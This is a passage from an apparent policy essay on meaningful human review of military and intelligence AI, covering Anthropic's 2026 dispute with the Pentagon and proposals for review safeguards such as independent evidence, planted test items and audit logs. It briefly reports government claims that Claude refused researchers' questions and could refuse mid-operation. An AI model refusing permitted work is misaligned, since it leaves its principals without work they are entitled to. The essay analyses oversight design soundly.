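The main British safeguard for intelligence work restricts access to data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a warrant for bulk interception must specify the purposes for which analysts may select material to examine, and a judicial commissioner must approve the warrant. An agency could comply fully even if its software ranked the selected messages badly. The warrant governs why an analyst may read the freight broker's messages, but not how she should check whether a model has correctly attributed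 them to him.

The European Union's general law on AI wouldn't fill such gaps, because it excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). European police must therefore follow stricter rules on human review when software flags an air passenger than that law imposes on an army whose software nominates a target.

### What Anthropic refused

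Suppliers can set their own limits through contracts. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued to obtain the documents. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), they show that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "enhance military decision making", among other purposes. The planned uses included military intelligence.

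The dispute with Anthropic began with a question about how the military was using its model, Claude. American forces had reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military used Claude through Palantir's software, and BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* says that an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir executive about Claude's role in the operation. Pentagon leaders took offence. They wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

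These exceptions barely affected intelligence analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed it among the "mission-critical applications" for which the government already used Claude. He also supported foreign intelligence work and distinguished fully autonomous weapons from "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine" (quoted in Borzou, 2026, *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots*).

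Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that AI behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar situations and could cause friendly fire or unintended escalation. Anthropic objected to surveillance because the law had not kept up with AI. The government may be able to obtain many separate records about a person lawfully, and AI could combine them into profiles of a whole population. No law explicitly prohibits this, and if so, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection against it.

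The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected that a company wanted to decide which lawful operations to support. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the military, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

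Commanders need to know in advance what their software won't do. A clear restriction in the contract could give them that knowledge, and if the Pentagon had no interest in the two uses, it would have lost little by accepting one. But "fully autonomous" is hard to define. The same weapons battery can be autonomous or not depending on how a switch is set, and a company that interpreted the phrase broadly might object in the middle of a war. At the same time, a spokesman's statement that the Pentagon has no interest in a use doesn't bind the next administration.

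### The position in December 2026

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation lets the government exclude a supplier and keep contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, threw out one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as requiring only a reasonable fear of the risk, not malicious intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency,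 and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse thinks the court will probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), but it had apparently not decided by early December. Until Anthropic wins, contractors that rely on Claude for federal work risk breaching their contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

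The two sides also disagree about how far Anthropic's restrictions go. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who complained in November that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and "battlefield management applications". The usage policy did prohibit weapons development, but a general ban on battlefield management would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's support for operational planning, or with Claude's reported use inside the Maven Smart System during the war on Iran. The Pentagon may have negotiated different terms from those for ordinary customers, or Michael may have read the policy more broadly than Anthropic does.

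Less is known about what the other suppliers accepted. In February an unnamed senior official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). The official also said that one of the three had accepted "all lawful purposes" and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The official was putting pressure on Anthropic, so had a reason to make it look isolated. Even without the safeguards for ordinary users, a contract can contain other limits.

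Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. By September about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin. A supplier's refusal therefore seems to have limited what the Pentagon could do with one model without restricting its wider use of AI for long.

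### What a ban on autonomous weapons leaves unregulated

The table applies three sets of rules to cases from earlier sections and to one example of mass surveillance. It uses the 2023 version of the American directive and the two exceptions that Anthropic requested in February.

| Use of AI | Do the UN weapons talks cover it? | Does Directive 3000.09 cover it? | Would Anthropic's exceptions rule it out? |
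|---|---|---|---|
| A munition searches villages and selects its own target | Yes | Yes, normally with senior approval | Yes |
| Officers approve 1,000 software-nominated targets at 2.4 minutes each | No | Only the weapons that carry out the attacks | No |
| A language model drafts the case against a foreign freight broker | No | No | No |
| A model builds profiles of a country's whole population from its citizens' records | No | No | Yes, if the country is the United States |
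| An agency puts one traveller on a watch list because of a model's match | No | No | Probably not |

The second row is the most worrying, because the same people could die as in the first row. B.'s 20-second checks in Gaza would satisfy a ban on fully autonomous weapons, since a person approved each target. Such a ban wouldn't have prevented the strike on the school in Minab either, because several people had reviewed the building.

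Anthropic's argument about reliability is also relevant when a model only recommends targets. A model too unpredictable to choose targets by itself will presumably recommend some wrong ones, so safety then depends on the reviewers. Reviewers can at least catch a bad recommendation, whereas a munition may be impossible to stop, but the two exceptions required nothing of reviewers.

The boundary of the surveillance exception is also uncertain. Amodei's statement was about Americans and explicitly supported foreign intelligence. Anthropic's later share prospectus describes a ban on "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). But the founders' letter in the same document says that the company already works with governments on "intelligence collection". In the explosives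 case, the agency filters 20 million messages a day to find one supply network across the border. Someone could call this mass surveillance because millions of strangers' messages pass through the filter, or foreign intelligence because of the few people the agency is looking for.

The law of war and human rights law still apply to some of these uses, but there are few specific requirements for the review itself, such as what evidence a reviewer must see. The House bill of July 2026 would add one for American forces by requiring a non-AI source. That requirement might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated database entry was a non-AI source.

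## Ways to make human review effective

### Evidence the software did not use

The House bill would accept any source that isn't AI. A better rule would require a source whose information doesn't come from the same place as the software's. To apply it, a reviewer can suppose that the software's information is wrong and ask whether the other source would still support it. A police report that names the freight broker as the second phone's owner would fail this test if the police had copied the name from the agency's file, because the report would repeat the file's mistake. A port guard who has seen who uses the phone would pass, because he would describe a different man if the software were wrong.

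Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. If an independent source confirms 90 percent of the correct nominations and 10 percent of the wrong ones, 820 remain, and ten of those are wrong. A source that repeats the software's records confirms all 1,000, including the 100 mistakes.

The rule directly addresses the failure at Minab, where reviewers and software relied on the same database entry. None of the experiments on automation bias tested it, so the argument for it relies on such incidents and on arithmetic. In the example, the agency loses 90 correct nominations and has to do the extra work of collecting more evidence. When no second source exists, an agency could let a single source justify a few extra questions at a border, but not an arrest or an air strike.

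### The analyst's answer before the machine's

An analyst who reads the model's draft first may never form her own view. Her agency could have her write down a provisional answer and a probability before the software shows its output.

Suppose that 1,000 items each have two possible answers, the system is right about 95 percent of them, and the analyst working alone is right about 90 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 860 items, and only five of those shared answers will be wrong. The other 140 items will include 45 of the system's 50 errors, so a colleague could find nearly all the system's errors by examining only those 140. If the analyst saw the system's answers first and always deferred, there would be no disagreements to examine, and all 50 errors would go unnoticed.

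The colleague is important because people tend to stick with their first answers. In the aircraft experiment at West Point, cadets answered before receiving advice and probably rejected more than half of the corrections. No participant saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much the order helped.

Analysts who answer first also have to work without the model's help, which is far too slow for 20 million messages. Answering first makes more sense for a few important judgements and a random sample of the rest. It won't expose a mistake in the evidence, because an analyst and a model that both start from the same wrong phone match will probably agree.

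### Fewer items, and longer review for some of them

A cap on outputs prevents the long queues that lead to rushed approvals. The agency works out how many items its reviewers can examine properly, and the software releases no more than that. Commanders who want more targets have to supply more reviewers. The cap also needs a fixed threshold, because limiting the number of names doesn't set a minimum for the evidence against each one. Reviewers also have to use the extra time, unlike the students who averaged ten seconds per list of faces.

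Strict review lets some real targets escape. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan. He says that at first Centcom's commander had to approve every bomb dropped there, and that restrictive rules once made American forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Deptula thinks a war with China could involve tens of thousands of targets a day, and that tools for checking civilian harm wouldn't apply to the main ones.

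However, the number of targets alone doesn't rule out review. At 9.6 minutes per target, 200 people could review 10,000 targets in an eight-hour day. That team would probably not be large for a force that can attack 10,000 targets in a day. Staff could also examine many fixed targets before a war began.

Even with a cap, not every item needs the same attention. van Diggelen (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, warns that supervising a machine as a failsafe is dull and time-consuming. In one of his alternatives, the machine does the routine work and a person takes over when a situation calls for a moral decision. In another, software recognises morally sensitive cases and leaves the decision to people.

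An intelligence agency could similarly send items to longer review when the model is uncertain. But uncertainty is a poor trigger by itself, because nobody in the review at Minab seems to have been uncertain. According to Albergotti, people normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an American strike, but they examine them more closely only if they notice something odd. Longer review should therefore also start automatically when the evidence is old or when a mistake could kill someone. The agency should also review a random sample of apparently routine items at the same length, because otherwise it won't learn which errors its triggers miss.

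### Vetting that planners cannot skip

Target vetting is optional under American doctrine, so planners in a hurry can skip it. An agency could make it mandatory by having the software block a target from the strike list until a vetting officer from outside the nominating team has approved it. The officer would have to record who uses the site now and the date of the newest evidence. Without such details, a mandatory check can become cursory, as when officers in Gaza reportedly confirmed only that a target was a man.

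The best evidence that compulsory review can have an effect comes from air passenger screening, where German reviewers rejected more than half of the flagged cases. But a name is much easier to check than a claim about who uses a building, and review takes time that a crew under missile attack doesn't have. Any self-defence exception to review should leave a record, so that investigators can see whether commanders used it for targets that could have waited.

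The vetting officer also has to be able to refuse without risking her career. A workable rule might be that her refusal takes effect immediately and needs only one sentence of explanation, and only a named superior can reverse it, in writing. The explanation should be short because, in the labelling experiment, extra effort discouraged people from correcting errors.

Reviewers may reject too much, though, if rejecting is safe for them and approving is risky. Managers should therefore protect individual decisions made in good faith but still measure how often each team rejects correct items. They should not reward reviewers for the number of targets they approve.

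### Logs that let investigators reconstruct a decision

Without good records, an agency can't tell whether a mistake came from the model, the data or the reviewer. For each item, a log should preserve:

- the versions of the model and the database, and the threshold in force
- the request that the model received, and any files it tried and failed to open
- the documents that the reviewer opened, and for how long
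- the reviewer's answer before and after seeing the output
- the name of the person who approved, rejected or reversed the result.

Agencies can easily forget to save the version of the database used at the time of a strike. If someone later corrects an entry and the agency keeps only the current copy, investigators will see a correct record and wonder how anyone misread it.

A log is useful only if someone reads it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American military assessments of civilian harm and reports that the assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets. When Airwars asked whether AI had caused an error in a strike on 2 February 2024, Centcom replied that there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting process. A complete log would have allowed Centcom to give a more definite answer.

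The storage that logs need is a minor problem compared with their effect on analysts. Analysts who know that their superiors count the documents they open may open documents without reading them. Although a log can prove that an analyst never looked at the call records, it can't prove that she understood them.

### Planted test items

Airports test whether baggage screeners are paying attention with software that occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. This is usually called threat image projection. The screener learns that it was a test only after she clears or stops the bag. Supervisors learn how often screeners detect such items, and screeners who may never see a real bomb get regular practice and feedback.

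An intelligence agency could test a filter in the same way. Suppose engineers plant 200 relevant messages in the stream and the filter flags 190 of them. Its estimated recall is 190/200, or 95 percent. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.03

Recall is therefore 95 percent, give or take about three points. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 1,800 planted messages.

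But the margin covers only sampling error. The estimate can also be wrong if the planted messages don't resemble the real ones, and engineers can easily make this mistake. If they copy messages from old cases that the filter discovered, they will test it on the kind of message it is good at finding. Suppose that a fifth of real suppliers call detonators "spare parts", that no planted message does, and that the filter misses all of these suppliers. The filter then finds 95 percent of the other four fifths, so its true recall is 76 percent. Better test messages would come from suppliers whom police or informants discovered without the filter's help.

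The messages also have to be varied. If the 200 messages come from 20 suppliers, and the filter finds every message from 19 of them and none from the twentieth, it again finds 190 out of 200. But the effective sample size is 20, so the margin of error is closer to ten percentage points than three.

The agency can also use planted items to test reviewers, as White and colleagues suggested for passport officers. It adds some nominations it knows are wrong and measures how many the reviewers catch. It should also add some it knows are correct and measure how many they reject. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 wrong nominations has a catch rate of 70 percent, give or take 20 percentage points, so small tests are better for judging a whole team than for ranking its members.

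Such a test might have exposed the weakness behind the Minab strike years before it happened. Trainers could have listed a known civilian building as a naval facility in a test copy of the database and sent the file to reviewers. If every reviewer had approved it, the agency would have learned that its review couldn't catch an outdated record, however careful the reviewers were.

Unlike a fake gun in an X-ray image, a planted target poses a serious danger because it has real coordinates. If the software failed to withdraw it after the test, an aircraft might attack it. For targeting, exercises on a separate copy of the system are safer than tests in the live queue, although reviewers who know they are in an exercise will probably be more careful than usual.

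### When software checks software

Before the Minab strike, Palantir had a tool for finding civilian buildings near proposed targets. Its engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the tool, called the Collateral Concern Check, searches within a chosen distance of a target for places such as schools and hospitals. It always searches the global No Strike List, and users choose what other data to include and how many times to run the check. Another application, Target Workbench, can use AI to look for signs of civilians in photographs, videos and social media posts. Users confirm or reject what it finds, and can then include the results in the check.

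According to the magazine, the No Strike List can be out of date. A check of this list alone would probably have missed the school in Minab, but one that also included recent photographs or reports from aid workers might have found it. It isn't publicly known whether Centcom ran the check on that building.

The settings matter as much as the data. Doubling the search distance quadruples the area searched, which in a town would bring up roughly four times as many buildings. A commander tired of warnings can get fewer by choosing a smaller distance. Someone who isn't responsible for the pace of strikes should therefore set the distance, and the log should record it.

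After the strike became public, Palantir built further tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets. According to a source cited by the Hindustan Times, they look for inconsistencies and "factors that would disqualify a target". An article in War on the Rocks goes further, proposing that AI be a permanent part of the targeting process and challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

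Whether a second machine check increases human control depends mostly on what people do when it finds nothing. Suppose 100 nominations are wrong and reviewers without the tool catch 70, so 30 pass. The tool flags 60 of the wrong nominations, and reviewers catch all of those. If they remain as careful as before with the other 40, they catch 28 and only 12 pass. But if they assume unflagged nominations are fine and catch only 20 percent of the 40, then 32 pass, more than without the tool. In this example, the tool reduces errors only if reviewers still catch more than a quarter of the wrong nominations it doesn't flag.

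Some Centcom staff reportedly made this mistake with Maven. Replacing the green tick with a message such as "no conflict found in two lists; newest entry for this site: 2019" would help. The reviewer could also record her own decision before seeing the result.

Human control also depends on what the tool is allowed to do. If the tool can only suspend a target and send the case to a person with the evidence, it gives that person a new reason to object. If the tool can clear a target, or if commanders cut the number of reviewers because they have bought it, people lose control even if errors fall.

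### Measuring control over a system's life

NATO STO, the alliance's science and technology organisation, concluded after a symposium on human control in information warfare that researchers need to develop robust ways to measure such control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, offers a partial basis for this by describing six dimensions of control that an earlier NATO team identified. Each is a matter of degree, which is how Klonowska thinks people should treat control. The table pairs each dimension with a suggested test that would suit intelligence analysts. The tests don't come from NATO.

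| Dimension of control | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Freedom to choose among possible actions | Count how often reviewers postpone an item or ask for more evidence, as well as how often they approve or reject |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Correct a wrong phone match and see whether the correction reaches every file that relied on it |
| Enough time | Measure how many planted errors reviewers catch under different time limits |
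| Understanding of the situation | Compare reviewers' descriptions of a site with new evidence they haven't seen |
| Understanding of the system | Ask reviewers which records the model used and how old they were |
| Ability to predict the system's behaviour | Ask reviewers how the output would change without one of the records, then run the model without it |

A questionnaire would be a poor substitute for these tests, because the reviewers of the Minab target would presumably have reported that they understood the situation.

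A NATO research group also drafted requirements that buyers could include in a system's specifications. One is that the system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, make a decision and act on it. The square brackets mark wording that each project has to replace with something measurable.

Planted errors can help set a minimum review time. Suppose reviewers catch 25 percent of planted errors in three minutes, 50 percent in six, 70 percent in 12 and 71 percent in 24. Twelve minutes is then a reasonable requirement. More time would hardly help, and reviewers would need better evidence to catch the remaining errors.

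Boardman and McNeish stress that control depends on every stage of a system's life, from the policies behind it through design, testing, training and use to a final "debrief". In the debrief, staff ask whether people are using the system as intended and report mistakes or a loss of human control. Boardman and McNeish consider this particularly important after engineers retrain a model or the military starts using it somewhere new. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude would have been an obvious time to repeat every test.

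They also warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control when the systems work together. In Minab, the tool that held the analyst's remark and the database that held the target may both have worked as designed. Testing either one alone would not have revealed that the two weren't connected.

### Figures an agency could publish

An agency could publish its rejection rate, the time its reviewers spend per item and the number of errors it discovers later, although each figure can be misleading by itself.

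The rejection rate combines good rejections with bad ones. If a share e of the items are wrong, reviewers catch a share c of those, and they also reject a share r of the correct items, then:

rejection rate = e × c + (1 − e) × r

Suppose that 10 percent of items are wrong. A team that catches 70 percent of the errors and rejects 5 percent of the correct items rejects 11.5 percent of all items. A team that catches only 20 percent of the errors and rejects about 10.6 percent of the correct items has the same overall rejection rate. Results from planted items would distinguish the two teams, so the agency should publish those results as well.

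Average review times can hide rushed decisions. A reviewer who spends one minute on each of nine items and 91 minutes on the tenth averages ten minutes per item. Publishing the median and the share of items reviewed in less than the required time would be more informative.

The number of errors an agency finds later depends on how hard it looks, and an agency that never re-examines its decisions will find none. A statement such as "we re-examined 400 approved items, chosen at random, and found 12 errors" is much more useful than a total error count, especially if the people who re-examined the items used new evidence. The agency also needs to re-examine a random sample of rejected items in the same way.

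Agencies will object that such figures could help an enemy, and precise thresholds and the results for particular search terms probably would. Those should go only to an oversight committee with access to secrets. Annual totals for a whole agency would reveal far less, and Germany already publishes how many passenger matches its reviewers reject. Staff may also try to improve the figures instead of the reviews, for example by leaving a file open during lunch to make the review look longer. Tests with planted items are harder to cheat.

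An article in Lawfare argues that the American military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and lacks only institutional commitment. The article probably overrates the tools, given the state of the target database. But published figures would at least reveal a lack of commitment, since a sudden fall in review time would appear in the next report.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) goes beyond regular reporting and calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The article says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so suspending the whole system mid-war would severely disrupt military operations. A narrower pause would be easier to accept. After Minab, for example, commanders could have suspended strikes on every target whose military status rested only on an old database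 entry, and continued with those analysts had confirmed from recent evidence.
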